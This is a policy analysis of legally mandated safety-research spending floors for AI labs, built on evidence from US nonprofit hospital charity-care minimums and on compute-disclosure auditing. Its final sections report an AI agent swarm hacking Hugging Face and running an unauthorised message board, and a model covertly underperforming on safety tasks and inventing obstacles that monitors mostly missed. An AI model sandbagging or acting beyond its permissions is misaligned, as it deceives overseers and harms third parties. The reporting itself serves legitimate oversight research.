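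The IRS counts indirect costs toward community benefit, which is reasonable, since a clinic needs heating and accountants as well as doctors. But it is hard to decide how much of a shared cost belongs to each activity. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on offices, lawyers and management, and its safety teams make up 5 percent of its staff and use 6 percent of its compute. Allocating the shared costs by headcount adds $50 million to safety spending, while allocating them by compute adds $60 million.

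The choice becomes much more important after a compute floor takes effect. If safety's share of compute rose to 25 percent, the second method would add $250 million, even if the lab had hired nobody and its offices and lawyers had not changed. Allocating overheads by headcount would be safer, because safety researchers need desks and managers and chip-hours don't. The regulator should also require the lab to divide all its overheads among all its activities by the same method. If each department chose its own, the shares could add up to more than the lab spends on overheads. The $1.50 cost of a chip-hour already includes the building and the maintenance staff, so a lab that also added these to its overheads would count them twice.

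Better records can raise the reported total without any change in the work. Fairless, Kocaj and Lenivy, tax advisers at the firm Crowe, write in *The Lown Institute 2025 Fair Share Spending Report* (2025) that improved documentation sometimes raises a hospital's reported community benefit by 3 to 4 percent with no new spending. Some of that increase is legitimate, because the hospital had failed to count work it was already doing. A lab would probably find much more uncounted work in its first year, since few labs have had a reason to label their safety work carefully. A regulator that measured growth from a lab's first report could mistake better record-keeping for more research.

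### Revenue from safety work

When hospitals report the cost of a community benefit activity, they subtract the revenue it earns. Labs should do the same, because they can sell some safety work. If a lab spends $30 million developing a tool that detects deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and companies pay $12 million to use it, the lab's contribution is $18 million. If they pay $40 million, the work is a profitable product and the contribution is zero. The lab shouldn't be able to avoid that result by recording the research in one department and the sales in another.

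Labs should also subtract grants and government contracts from their contributions. If the OpenAI Foundation paid OpenAI $100 million for safety research and OpenAI didn't subtract it, the foundation could report the money as a gift while the company reported it as its own safety spending.

The harder case is safety work that helps a lab sell its main products. Companies may choose a model because it leaks less confidential data or refuses dangerous requests, and accountants can't determine how much of a subscription fee comes from that. Hospitals have a milder version of this problem, since a free clinic can improve a hospital's reputation and bring in paying patients. Schedule H requires them to deduct only direct revenue. A similar rule for labs would count some commercially valuable work at full cost, so it would be better to exclude product work from the list of qualifying research.

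Direct revenue can also arrive late. A hospital usually receives payment within months of treating a patient, but a lab might develop a monitoring tool in 2027 and first sell it in 2029. If the law counted only revenue from the year of the spending, the lab would receive full credit for the research and keep the later revenue. The law could instead require the lab to subtract that revenue from its safety spending in the year the money arrives, up to the amount it originally reported for the project. The lab would then have to keep records by project for several years, and the revenue would still be hard to trace if the lab merged its safety tools into a general subscription.

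## Whether a minimum raises spending

A spending minimum helps only if organisations do more because of it. Additionality is the part of their reported spending that would not have happened without the minimum, and it can be very small even when reported totals are large. Several American states have set minimums for nonprofit hospitals. Three studies, covering Texas, Illinois and Oregon, found no clear rise in average spending.

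### Texas: a floor most hospitals already met

Starting in 1993, Texas required nonprofit hospitals to spend at least 4 percent of net patient revenue on charity care to keep their tax exemption. *Do non-profit hospitals provide more charity care* (Kennedy, Burney and colleagues, 2010) examined the hospitals' finances from 1992 to 1997. On average, hospitals that had spent less than 4 percent increased their charity care to meet the threshold. Hospitals that had spent more cut theirs, although that result was only marginally significant. The low spenders made up less than a fifth of the sample, and average charity care did not rise, even though more Texans were losing their insurance.

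In 1995 the legislature let hospitals deduct bad debts from the revenue used to calculate the minimum. For a hospital with $100 million in net patient revenue and $10 million in bad debts, the minimum would fall from $4 million to $3.6 million. After the change, the hospitals with higher profit margins reduced their charity care, though they could best afford it.

The Texas study compared nonprofit hospitals only with each other, so it can't separate the law's effect from anything else that changed in those years. Some of the change in charity care may also be regression to the mean, since hospitals that report unusually high or low amounts one year often report more typical amounts the next, whatever the law requires.

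The Texas minimum still binds few hospitals. The Texas Hospital Association's *Nonprofit Charity Care and Community Benefit in Texas* (2026) reports that all 127 hospitals subject to the law met it in 2024, and that together they spent $3.4 billion, or 162 percent, more than the 4 percent standard required. Taken literally, those figures mean the standard required about $2.1 billion and the hospitals provided about $5.5 billion. The association attributes part of the surplus to the state's high uninsured rate.

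Hospitals can also satisfy the law without spending 4 percent on free treatment. Losses on Medicaid patients count towards the 4 percent, along with free treatment. Fifty hospitals held a designation for treating the most Medicaid and low-income patients, which satisfies the law by itself. According to the Texas Hospital Association's *Charity Care FAQ* (2026), the others can meet the percentage test, provide charity care worth more than their tax benefits, or show that their charity care is reasonable given local needs and their resources. About 5 percent of hospitals choose the last option each year.

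A minimum for labs could easily end up in the same position. If Congress required labs to spend 3 percent of their compute on safety, Anthropic might already comply, since its published figure for one week in July implies very roughly 3.6 percent. A regulator could then report full compliance in the first year even though no lab had shifted any compute to safety.

### How a floor can lower the average

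Suppose five organisations of equal size spend 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 percent of their budgets on a public purpose, an average of 4.4 percent. The government then sets a floor of 4 percent. The new average depends on what the two organisations above the floor do.

| Organisation | Before the floor | Everyone moves to the floor | Only the top spender cuts | No one above the floor may cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
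| A | 1% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| B | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| C | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| D | 6% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| E | 9% | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Average | 4.4% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 5.4% |

If every organisation moves to 4 percent, the minimum lowers average spending. Even if only organisation E cuts back, its 5-point reduction cancels the increases at A and B. The last column shows a maintenance-of-effort rule, under which organisations already above the minimum may not cut their spending to that level. The average rises by one point, and 5 of the 27 points of spending that organisations report are additional.

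An organisation that already spends more than the minimum has several reasons to cut back. The extra spending earns no legal credit, and its managers can now cite an official figure for what is enough. A lab also has a competitive reason to cut, because it can use any chips it takes back from safety research to develop its next model.

A lower average isn't always a worse result. In Gan's model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so a lab learns more from the first few percentage points of spending than from later ones. Applied separately to the five organisations, the formula gives almost the same average speed of learning when all of them spend 4 percent as before the floor, although total spending has fallen by 9 percent. With the maintenance-of-effort rule, the learning that depends on dedicated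 compute is about 16 percent faster than before the floor, and overall learning is about 8 percent faster.

Gan's racing model also gives a reason to care most about the lab that spends least on safety, because a catastrophe at any lab harms everyone. A minimum that raised that lab's spending from 1 to 4 percent could be worth having even if a higher-spending lab cut back. But this argument assumes that the lowest spender is also the most dangerous lab. It is weaker if labs publish their safety research, because the low spender could then use what the higher spender had learned, and a cut by the higher spender would hurt both.

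### Illinois: the lowest spenders rose, then fell back

Since 2012 Illinois has required nonprofit hospitals to provide charity care worth at least as much as the property tax they avoid. A hospital that falls short can lose its property tax and sales tax exemptions. *Holding Hospitals Accountable* (Rothbart and Yoon, 2019) followed 105 general hospitals from 2009 to 2015. In 2009, 82 were nonprofit, 17 were government hospitals and 6 were for-profit. Because the law applied only to the nonprofits, the study could compare changes at those hospitals with changes at the others, which the Texas study could not do.

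Nonprofit hospitals spent 2.14 percent of the value of their services on charity care in 2009. After the law took effect, that share rose by 0.09 to 0.29 percentage points relative to the other hospitals, depending on the factors controlled for. None of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the share of patients receiving charity care did not clearly change. But the sample was so small that the study could have missed a useful effect. One of its more demanding estimates is compatible with changes from a fall of 0.15 points to a rise of 0.49, which would be almost a quarter of what nonprofits had been spending.

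Rothbart and Yoon then divided the nonprofits into thirds by their charity spending in 2006 to 2008. Using years before the study period reduces the risk of mistaking ordinary fluctuations for a response to the law. In the bottom third, which had spent less than 1.29 percent, charity care rose by 0.46 to 0.49 percentage points, or $460,000 to $490,000 a year for a hospital with $100 million in services. In the top third, which had spent more than 1.82 percent, charity care fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

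The study's year-by-year estimates imply that the lowest spenders' charity care rose and then fell back, which the averages for the years after 2012 don't show. Relative to hospitals outside the law, it was about 0.5 points higher in 2013 than in 2011, but less than 0.1 points higher by 2015. From 2011 to 2015, the top third's charity care fell by almost 0.9 points. The gap between the two groups narrowed from about 2.2 points to 1.2, mostly because the top third gave less.

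The law may not have caused that decline. Illinois expanded Medicaid in 2014, and charity care stood to fall most at the hospitals that treated the most charity patients, as those patients gained insurance. Rothbart and Yoon acknowledge that they could not account for Medicaid. The expansion also affected the comparison group, mostly small government hospitals in rural counties. Nationally, Kanter and colleagues found that charity and subsidised care at nonurban hospitals fell by 0.85 points after expansion. Medicaid expansion could therefore have biased the estimate in either direction.

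Illinois law also gave the six for-profit hospitals in the comparison group a new income tax credit for free and discounted care, up to the amount of property tax they paid. If the credit led them to give more, the nonprofits' response would look smaller than it was, but six hospitals could not have changed the result much.

Rothbart and Yoon attribute the weak effect to the new standard being clear but low. Before 2012, Illinois expected hospitals to provide charity to the best of their ability, without defining that, and had already tried to tax hospitals it considered ungenerous, so a hospital could not be sure how much was enough. The new law set an exact minimum, and most hospitals were already providing more. A policy brief, *Do Minimum Charity Care Provision Requirements Increase Provision of Charity Care*, adds that outside incentives may have displaced hospitals' own motivation to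 help. The spending data can't distinguish that from hospitals realising that they were giving more than the law required.

Frontier labs are now in a position somewhat like that of Illinois hospitals before 2012. They face public criticism and possible legislation, but no law sets how much they must spend. If the legal minimum were 3 percent, a lab that spends 6 percent could easily answer critics who want 20 percent by saying it already spends twice the minimum. This may be a bigger drawback of a low minimum than any of the compliance costs, and it would be hard to measure.

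### Oregon: floors set hospital by hospital

Oregon tried to avoid both problems. Its law, House Bill 3076, gives each nonprofit hospital its own minimum for total community benefit spending, based on its past spending and its finances. A profitable hospital has to spend more than a struggling one, and any hospital can challenge its minimum within 30 days. The law also made hospitals offer more generous financial assistance and restricted how they collect debts. The assistance rules came first, in 2019 or 2020 (accounts differ), and the first minimums applied to spending in 2022.

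*Oregon Not-for-Profit Hospital Community Benefit Policy* (2025) compared spending after Oregon's law with what earlier trends would have predicted, using 2011 to 2022 data on 56 of the state's 60 nonprofit hospitals. Total community benefit spending did not change. Spending on wider community programmes, such as housing and health improvement, fell by 0.18 percentage points of operating expenses, or about $472,000 per hospital. Among the third of hospitals that had spent least, charity care fell by 0.41 points while subsidised services rose by 0.63. Hospitals in the middle third cut subsidised services by 0.74 points, or about $2.7 million each.

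The third of hospitals that had spent the most did not cut back, as Oregon had hoped when it set a separate minimum for each hospital. But the evidence on these minimums covers only one year, at the end of a pandemic that disrupted hospital finances and Medicaid enrolment, and the study had no comparison group. The study suggests the state may have set the minimums too low. The formula counted past spending in only 4 of the 17 categories that hospitals report, so a hospital that spent heavily on the other 13 could receive a minimum well below its actual total.

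A later study of Oregon did find an increase. *Financial Assistance Policy, Hospital Charity Care, and Medical Debt in Collections* (Santos, Lindrooth and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 Oregon hospitals with 540 nonprofits in states that had expanded Medicaid but had no similar assistance policy. Oregon's rules provide free care to patients with incomes below twice the federal poverty level and a discount to those with incomes up to four times that level. Charity care rose by 0.31 points more at the Oregon hospitals than at the comparison hospitals, with a margin of error from 0.16 to 0.45. The share of residents with medical debt in collections also fell by 1.67 points more in Oregon, but that difference had disappeared by 2022.

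Charity care in Oregon rose before the state's law took effect, which complicates the result. In 2017 legislators introduced a bill that would have made hospitals spend 5 percent of operating expenses on community benefit. The bill did not become law, and the state hospital association helped draft a milder alternative the next year. While those bills were pending, charity care rose from 1.88 to 2.38 percent of operating expenses, 0.50 percentage points more than in the comparison states after adjustment for other factors. The rise stopped after the milder law took effect, and charity care averaged 2.34 percent from 2019 to 2022. Santos and colleagues found no significant gain in 2020 to 2022 over the years when the bills were pending.

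Hospitals may therefore have responded more to the threat of a floor than to the law that passed, perhaps to show that a stricter rule was unnecessary. One state is weak evidence for this, since something else in Oregon could have raised charity care in 2017. The timing may also explain why the two Oregon studies have different findings on charity care. Charity care spending had climbed just before the law, so a study that projects Oregon's own trend forward can find a decline even if hospitals only stopped increasing it.

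The Oregon record suggests that a lab expecting a minimum might raise the share of its spending that goes to safety while Congress is still debating the law. A regulator that measured only from the day of enactment would miss that effect. Setting a separate minimum for each institution also looks more practical for five labs than for Oregon's 60 hospitals, because a regulator could study each lab closely. The regulator would need to base each minimum on all of a lab's qualifying work, since a formula that counted only the easily measured part would repeat Oregon's mistake.

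### Comparisons between states

Two national studies compared hospitals in states with and without minimums. Singh, Young and colleagues (2018), in *State-Level Community Benefit Regulation and Nonprofit Hospitals' Provision of Community Benefits*, used 5,384 annual filings from 2009 to 2011. They estimated how each of four kinds of state rule was related to spending, controlling for factors such as hospital size, local income and the share of people without insurance. The differences below are in percentage points of operating expenses.

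| State rule | Jurisdictions with the rule, 2011 | All community benefit | Direct patient care | Community health programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report community benefit | 30 | +0.75 | +0.95 | −0.10 |
| Assess community health needs | 10 | +1.00 | +0.57 | +0.21 |
| Spend a minimum amount | 4 | −1.06 | −1.10 | +0.19 |
| Use a minimum income standard for charity care | 10 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

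Hospitals in states with a minimum spent about one percentage point less than hospitals elsewhere; the national average was 7.6 percent. This does not show that the minimums reduced spending. Only Nevada, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah had one, so anything unusual about those states affects the result. States may also have adopted minimums because their hospitals spent little. Singh and colleagues could not check how much hospitals spent before the rules, because all the rules predated 2009, when national spending data began.

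The same weakness applies to the more encouraging figures, because states whose hospitals already gave a lot might have found it easier to pass a reporting law. Still, reporting and needs assessment are cheap, and nothing in these results suggests that they reduce total spending. A legislator unsure about a minimum for labs could start by requiring only reporting, with little to lose.

Tahk's *Tax-Exempt Hospitals and Their Communities* analysed 2,158 tax returns for 2012 and found no significant relationship between a state minimum and total community benefit spending. The median hospital spent 7.45 percent of its expenses on community benefit. For such a hospital, the main estimate is that a state minimum is associated with spending about 0.3 percentage points more, with a margin of error from roughly half a point less to 1.2 points more.

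Tahk's data are more useful for estimating how many hospitals a minimum would have required to spend more. Charity care, Medicaid losses and other public programmes together made up 5.04 percent of the median hospital's expenses. That was just above the minimum in a draft federal bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, so the bill would have required almost half of all hospitals to spend more. The Texas minimum required more from fewer than a fifth of the hospitals in Kennedy and colleagues' sample. A regulator can't set a minimum according to how many labs it would affect without knowing what each one already spends, and no such figures exist for most labs.

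### Hospitals that owe no such duty

For-profit hospitals pay taxes and don't have to provide community benefits, yet many provide as much free care as nonprofits. One study that the Congressional Research Service cites found that for every $100 of expenses, nonprofit hospitals spent $2.30 on charity care, for-profits $3.80 and government hospitals $4.10. Testimony to a House committee put charity care at 2 percent of operating revenue at nonprofits and 3.2 percent at for-profits.

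Another study found no statistically significant difference in charity care spending between nonprofits and for-profits after controlling for size, location and whether the hospital trains doctors. But small nonprofits spent a larger share of expenses on charity care than small for-profits (3.1 percent compared with 1.8), while large nonprofits spent a smaller share than large for-profits (2.6 percent compared with 3.7). Rothbart and Yoon found that in Illinois before 2012, nonprofits gave considerably more charity care than the state's few for-profits, but no more than government hospitals in the same county.

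These comparisons don't prove that the nonprofit duty has no effect, because the amount of free care a hospital provides also depends on how many uninsured people live nearby. A for-profit hospital in a city with many uninsured patients will treat some of them free whatever the tax code requires. For the same reason, a nonprofit's reported total is a poor measure of how much charity care the tax exemption adds, since some of that care would happen without the exemption.

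Labs also do some safety work for ordinary business reasons and would do it without a mandate. Researchers could not estimate how much by comparing covered labs with exempt ones, because an American law would cover all the American labs, and Chinese labs operate under different rules and publish little about their safety budgets.

An older hospital programme gives better evidence that a duty can make organisations do more. Under the Hill-Burton Act of 1946, the federal government helped pay for hospital buildings, and in return the hospitals had to provide charity care for a fixed period. *Public vs. Private Provision of Charity Care* (Almond, Currie and Simeonova, 2010) examines all births in Florida from 1989 to 2003, as these obligations ran out. When a private hospital's duty ended, it quickly took fewer charity cases, and those mothers went to public hospitals instead. The duty had evidently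 made private hospitals treat patients they would otherwise have turned away.

While the duty lasted, however, the private hospitals chose the least risky maternity patients and gave them less intensive care, though this did not harm the patients' health. A lab under a binding minimum would have a similar incentive to choose the safety projects that are cheapest for it, such as studies on small or old models. That work could fully qualify without addressing the hardest problems. A regulator could not detect this kind of selection from the amount spent, so it would need outside researchers to look at which projects the lab had passed over.

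### What a floor would add at a lab

The hypothetical large lab has a $35 billion compute bill and now spends about $1.3 billion on safety, or 3.6 percent of that bill. The table shows the most each minimum could add to safety spending, assuming the lab does exactly what the law requires.

| Floor, as a share of compute | Required | Most it could add | Additional share of the required spending |
|---|---|---|---|
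| 3% | $1.05 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| 5% | $1.75 billion | $0.5 billion | 28% |
| 10% | $3.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 64% |
| 25% | $8.75 billion | $7.5 billion | 86% |

These are upper limits, because the lab could also reclassify work it already does. Under the 5 percent floor, it could comply without changing its work by describing half a billion dollars of ordinary experiments as safety research. Under the 25 percent floor, it would have to reclassify $7.5 billion, which an auditor would be much more likely to notice.

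The disappointing hospital results mostly come from floors close to what hospitals already spent, so they don't show that a 25 percent floor for labs would fail. No lab is likely to be spending more than that already, so the floor would be unlikely to lead any lab to cut back. The hospital record is a better guide to the compromise Congress might reach. Legislators who want the companies' support, or fear harming the weaker ones, will tend to choose a minimum that most companies can already meet. In Texas and Illinois, minimums like that led to small increases among the hospitals that spent least and probably some cuts among those that spent most.

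A maintenance-of-effort rule would make a modest floor more useful, but it needs a baseline. Labs know their past spending, but the regulator does not. If the law set the baseline in a future year, each lab would have a reason to keep its safety share low until then. A baseline from before the bill's introduction would avoid that. Labs would have to reconstruct the figure from old computing records, some of them poorly labelled, using the same definitions that apply later. But with five companies, auditors could examine each reconstruction in detail.

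The rule should protect a share of the lab's compute rather than a fixed number of chip-hours, because a fixed amount, such as the one OpenAI pledged in 2023, becomes a smaller share as the lab grows.

A permanent rule on shares could also discourage temporary increases. Suppose a lab spending 6 percent wants to spend 9 percent for a year to finish a large project. Its managers might decide against it if the law would then hold the lab to 9 percent indefinitely. The regulator could instead use an average over the previous two years, or let a lab reduce its share by no more than one point a year. Under the second option, a lab would need five years to go from 9 percent to a 4 percent minimum. That is a long time in AI, and outsiders would see the decline early enough to object. The regulator could also exempt increases that a lab announced in advance as temporary, although a lab could then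 label most of its increases that way.

Even with a good baseline, nobody will be able to estimate the effect of a lab mandate the way researchers did for hospitals. Rothbart and Yoon had 105 hospitals and still could not rule out a sizeable increase in spending. With five labs, one company's training schedule could change the average more than the law did. A regulator would have to judge whether the law raised each lab's spending by comparing that spending with the lab's earlier records and asking what it had planned before the law.

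## Reporting and auditing the spending

A regulator can compare a lab's spending with its earlier records only if the lab reports the same categories every time and outsiders can check the figures. Government auditors have found gaps in the hospitals' reporting form, Schedule H, and a reporting rule for labs could avoid them.

### What Schedule H leaves out

The IRS intends the form to cover all six factors of the community benefit standard, but it tells hospitals to report on only three: emergency care, treatment for all patients able to pay, and surplus funds spent on training and research. It mentions the other three (an open medical staff, a community board and surplus spent on better facilities) only as examples of what a hospital might put in a written description. When GAO read filings for 2015 to 2018, it found that some hospitals described all three of these and others did not address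 them. If a filing doesn't mention a community board, a reader can't tell whether the hospital lacked one or just didn't write about it.

The IRS publishes the numbers from Schedule H as machine-readable data files but leaves out the written descriptions, so anyone comparing hospitals on those three factors has to obtain and read each return. IRS officials told GAO that hospitals already report their spending on facilities elsewhere on Form 990, but GAO found that those entries don't separate such improvements from other costs. Hospital representatives said that some of their members did not know whether to report certain work as community benefit or as community building, so two hospitals could report the same programme differently.

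Some hospitals also leave required sections blank. In 2016, 30 hospitals reported no spending on community benefit, down from 48 in 2014, and some of the 30 had not filled in that part of the form. Those hospitals may have spent nothing, or they may have run clinics without reporting them. The IRS says it sends back forms that are materially incomplete. Its statisticians also correct some obvious errors in the public files, but not in the returns that IRS reviewers read, so the public and the reviewers can have different figures for the same hospital.

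Group totals leave out more information than blank sections do. An organisation that runs several hospitals reports one community benefit total for all of them, and 46 percent of hospital facilities belonged to such groups in 2016. In GAO's example, an organisation with five facilities reports $24 million. Nobody outside the organisation could tell if two of the facilities had provided $12 million each and the other three nothing.

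A few hospitals with the charitable exemption don't have to file Form 990. According to TIGTA's *Vague and Outdated Guidance Creates Challenges for Tax-Exempt Hospital Oversight* (2025), these include some government-run hospitals and, generally, church-affiliated hospitals that claim to be churches. They still have to meet the requirements of Section 501(r).

The IRS has changed little since GAO's report. It edited the instructions to say that hospitals' answers should include all the community benefit factors, but it left the form unchanged, telling TIGTA that the schedule gives hospitals appropriate flexibility. In October 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation on the form as open because hospitals reported three factors in free text, which the public data leave out. The IRS considered reporting by facility but rejected it in August 2021. It reasoned that the exemption applies to the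 whole organisation, so facility figures would add to everyone's work without helping it administer the tax. But hospitals already report by facility on their Section 501(r) duties, and GAO had suggested that reporting everything at one level might save them work.

IRS officials also argued that hospitals reuse the previous year's form and that a new one takes time to design and test. That is a real burden when thousands of organisations have to adapt, but it would be much smaller for five labs reporting for the first time, and a regulator could design the form properly from the start. The form should require a number for every category, even if it is zero, and written explanations should accompany the numbers without replacing them.

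A group total is the right figure for checking whether a company has met a spending floor, because the duty would fall on the company. But a regulator would also need a breakdown by business. If Alphabet reported one safety total for all its businesses, spending on preventing advertising fraud could conceal a small safety budget at Google DeepMind.

### Verified compute allocation disclosure

Schedule H also has no built-in check, since hospitals fill it in themselves. Under the main proposal for labs, verified compute allocation disclosure, an outside auditor would verify each report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a first step towards slowing AI development. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on a lab's research needs an account of all its compute, because the lab could otherwise do the forbidden work on compute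 that nobody monitors. A safety floor needs the same account, because the regulator has to know the lab's total compute and how much of it goes to safety.

Dean and Larsen set out the procedure. The lab starts by logging every job on its chips in one database, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. What else it records depends on the kind of job:

- for research, who owns the job and which code and data it uses;
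- for customers' requests, the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the lab will train on the conversation;
- for the staff's own use of the lab's models, the same basic details and any research jobs that the model launched;
- for safety monitoring, the model that does the monitoring and the job it watches.

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many experiments themselves. Without a record of which agent or person launched each job, an auditor who found a suspicious one would not know whom to ask about it.

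The lab then converts the hours on its different chips into one unit, and the conversion rate can change the reported share considerably. Suppose a lab uses 60 million hours on old chips and 40 million on new ones in one period, and safety teams get 10 million of the new-chip hours. If a new chip counts as two old ones, safety's share is 20 million out of 140 million, or 14 percent. If it counts as four, the share is 40 million out of 220 million, or 18 percent. A lab could defend either rate, because a new chip may be twice as fast at one kind of work and four times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen would make each lab publish its rates. For a legal minimum, the regulator should set one rate for each type of chip and apply it to every lab.

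Next, an AI classifier and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability and other work. A safety floor would need a separate label for safety research. Finally, the lab estimates how much of its compute was idle.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented figures for a lab that is not slowing down.

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customers' conversations that the lab also trains on | 2% |
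| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Safeguards (models that check for misuse) | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Even if all the other research concerned safety, the lab could describe its safety share in several ways. Safety is 4 percent of all compute, 4.3 percent of active compute (which excludes idle chips), 5.9 percent of research compute, or 8.6 percent of active compute if the safeguards count too. A lab that published only one percentage could choose the highest, but anyone with the full table can calculate all four.

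The lab would publish a report like this perhaps every two weeks. The report would give the estimate, explain the method, list the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error. Projects that use more compute would be more likely to appear in the random sample of about 30 projects from outside capability research.

Dean and Larsen want labs to make their reports through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would begin with the safety frameworks that California already requires under SB 53, then move to financial disclosures or a regulation with strong penalties. They expect much of the benefit to come from checks inside the company, because a chief executive and board who could be liable for a false report would want their staff to check it first.

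### How a lab could misreport

Lifland divides the auditor's work into checking that the lab uses the visible compute as it claims and checking that it has no other compute. A lab could fail either check without altering its log.

Leaving capability compute out of its report helps a lab meet a safety floor because it shrinks the total. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute under a 25 percent floor, and 20 of them go to safety research. If it moves 20 units of capability research to outside chips and doesn't report them, it can truthfully say that safety research used 20 of the 80 units on its own chips, exactly 25 percent. A lab could also do this without renting chips. Lifland notes that a company could use another company's public models for its own AI research. The other company would log that work as serving a customer, so neither report would show it as research.

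Hidden compute is fairly easy to look for because chips are expensive and few companies have many of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future. An auditor could check a lab's compute log against its financial accounts. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), the company's securities filing reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. If a chip-hour cost $1.50 on average, that would pay for about 5.9 billion chip-hours. If the company's log contained only 5 billion, the auditor would ask about the missing 0.9 billion. The auditor could also compare the log with the records of the cloud companies and chip suppliers that the lab pays.

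A bill can't show what the lab did with the chips, so mislabelled work is harder to detect. Work can be mislabelled without anyone lying. If managers need a certain safety total, researchers will describe borderline experiments in terms that help reach it, and the classifier will learn from those descriptions. Dean and Larsen would require the company to state in each report that it isn't doing this, as they would for outside compute.

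The random sample of projects gives that statement some force. Suppose a tenth of the compute that a lab reports as other research goes to disguised capability experiments. Thirty projects drawn in proportion to compute would include at least one disguised project about 96 percent of the time. If readers recognised such a project from its description only one time in five, the chance of catching one would fall to about 45 percent for each report. The chance of catching at least one over four reports, or about two months, would be above 90 percent. This assumes that readers miss projects at random. If the lab had found wording that always fooled them, more reports wouldn't help, so the auditor should also inspect the code behind some of the descriptions.

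Another gap is that some customers' contracts prevent the lab from keeping their text, so the log would record the amount of text but not its content. This hardly affects a minimum for safety research, since customers' compute counts toward the total however they use it. It would matter more if the law also set a minimum for serving customers, because a company connected to the lab could pose as a private customer and do research for the lab.

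Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could still deceive the auditor, and that employees could misreport without their leaders' knowledge. They also concede that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit on research would give labs strong reasons to attack the procedure. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed audit, not a measured error rate, and Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

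An error of that size would matter more for a safety floor than for the cap on capability research that Dean and Larsen have in mind. If the 6 percent refers to all the lab's compute, a cap could still work, since capability research takes about two thirds of the total in their example. A lab that reported 25 percent for safety might be spending 19 percent, which is still far above current levels. But a 5 percent floor would be smaller than the error. At the hypothetical lab with a $35 billion compute bill, 6 percent is $2.1 billion, more than the $1.3 billion it now spends on safety compute. An auditor could not show whether such a lab had met or missed a low floor.

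### The auditors that labs have agreed to hire

Signatories to the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, which gives labs a reason to set up audits soon. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan. An auditor could also check all the accord's other commitments without looking at how the company divides its compute. A company that wanted to make its safety spending credible could add a review of its compute logs to the auditor's contract while that contract is still new.

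Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide them, but the question is fair. In 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect the accounting firms that audit listed companies, after those firms had approved misleading accounts for clients who paid them. The accord's deadlines include no equivalent for AI auditors. Because there are only five frontier labs, an audit firm that lost one client would lose a large part of its business in this field, so it would have a stronger incentive to please the client than in ordinary accounting. A regulator could choose each lab's auditor and collect the fee from the lab.

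Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. That is mainly a problem for auditors who test what a model can do. Counting chip-hours will work much the same way next year, although classifying research will get harder as AI agents run more of it.

An investigation at OpenAI in 2026 gives some idea of the work involved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked into an incident in which a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up without permission. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR's small team used AI to read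 it all, which cost roughly $400,000. At the end, the team still had doubts about whether its AI had reported accurately on the agents.

The money would be trivial for a frontier lab. A bigger problem is that METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. An investigator who depends on the company's systems to read its records can work only as fast as the company allows. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors extensive access inside each lab, but they would also need their own computing budget. They should check a lab's records with another company's model, because the lab's own model could share the faults of the systems under review. Auditing compute takes much less reading than reconstructing an incident, since most entries are numbers and the auditor can sample the rest.

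### Chip-hours do not measure research

Even if an auditor confirmed every chip-hour in the log, the regulator would know how much compute went to safety research but not whether the research was any good. Schedule H similarly records what a health programme cost but not whether it made anyone healthier.

AI does a growing share of the research at labs, and OpenAI has found that a model can covertly do worse work on safety than on capability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks, described as either capability research or safety research. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items under the capability description and about 10 percent under the safety description. Staff had already seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, behaviour that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed.

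If the two kinds of task used the same compute, the models produced about five eighths as much per chip on safety research as on capability research. Suppose the hypothetical large lab met a 25 percent floor with $8.75 billion of compute, and models with this fault did all the work. The lab would get about as much from that compute as from $5.5 billion spent on capability research, and the auditor would still report full compliance. This case is extreme because people still direct the research and the tasks covered only some kinds of safety work.

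The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks the model arguably should have openly refused some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. An open refusal would at least appear in the lab's records, whereas a weak attempt looks like ordinary research that failed.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. The gap in the newer model grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find its exact cause. A clean result for one model is therefore weak evidence that the next will be clean. Auditors could repeat OpenAI's comparison on every model that a lab uses for safety research. The test is fairly cheap, and it only requires grading the same tasks under both descriptions, without deciding which research is important.

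Much safety research has no answer that a grader can check, so somebody has to judge whether a project was worth doing. To test whether AI could help, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and compared the models' choices with those of experts (*TASTE*, August 2026). The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. Guessing would average 50 percent, and with only 92 pairs a guesser would score 60 or better about one time in 25. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

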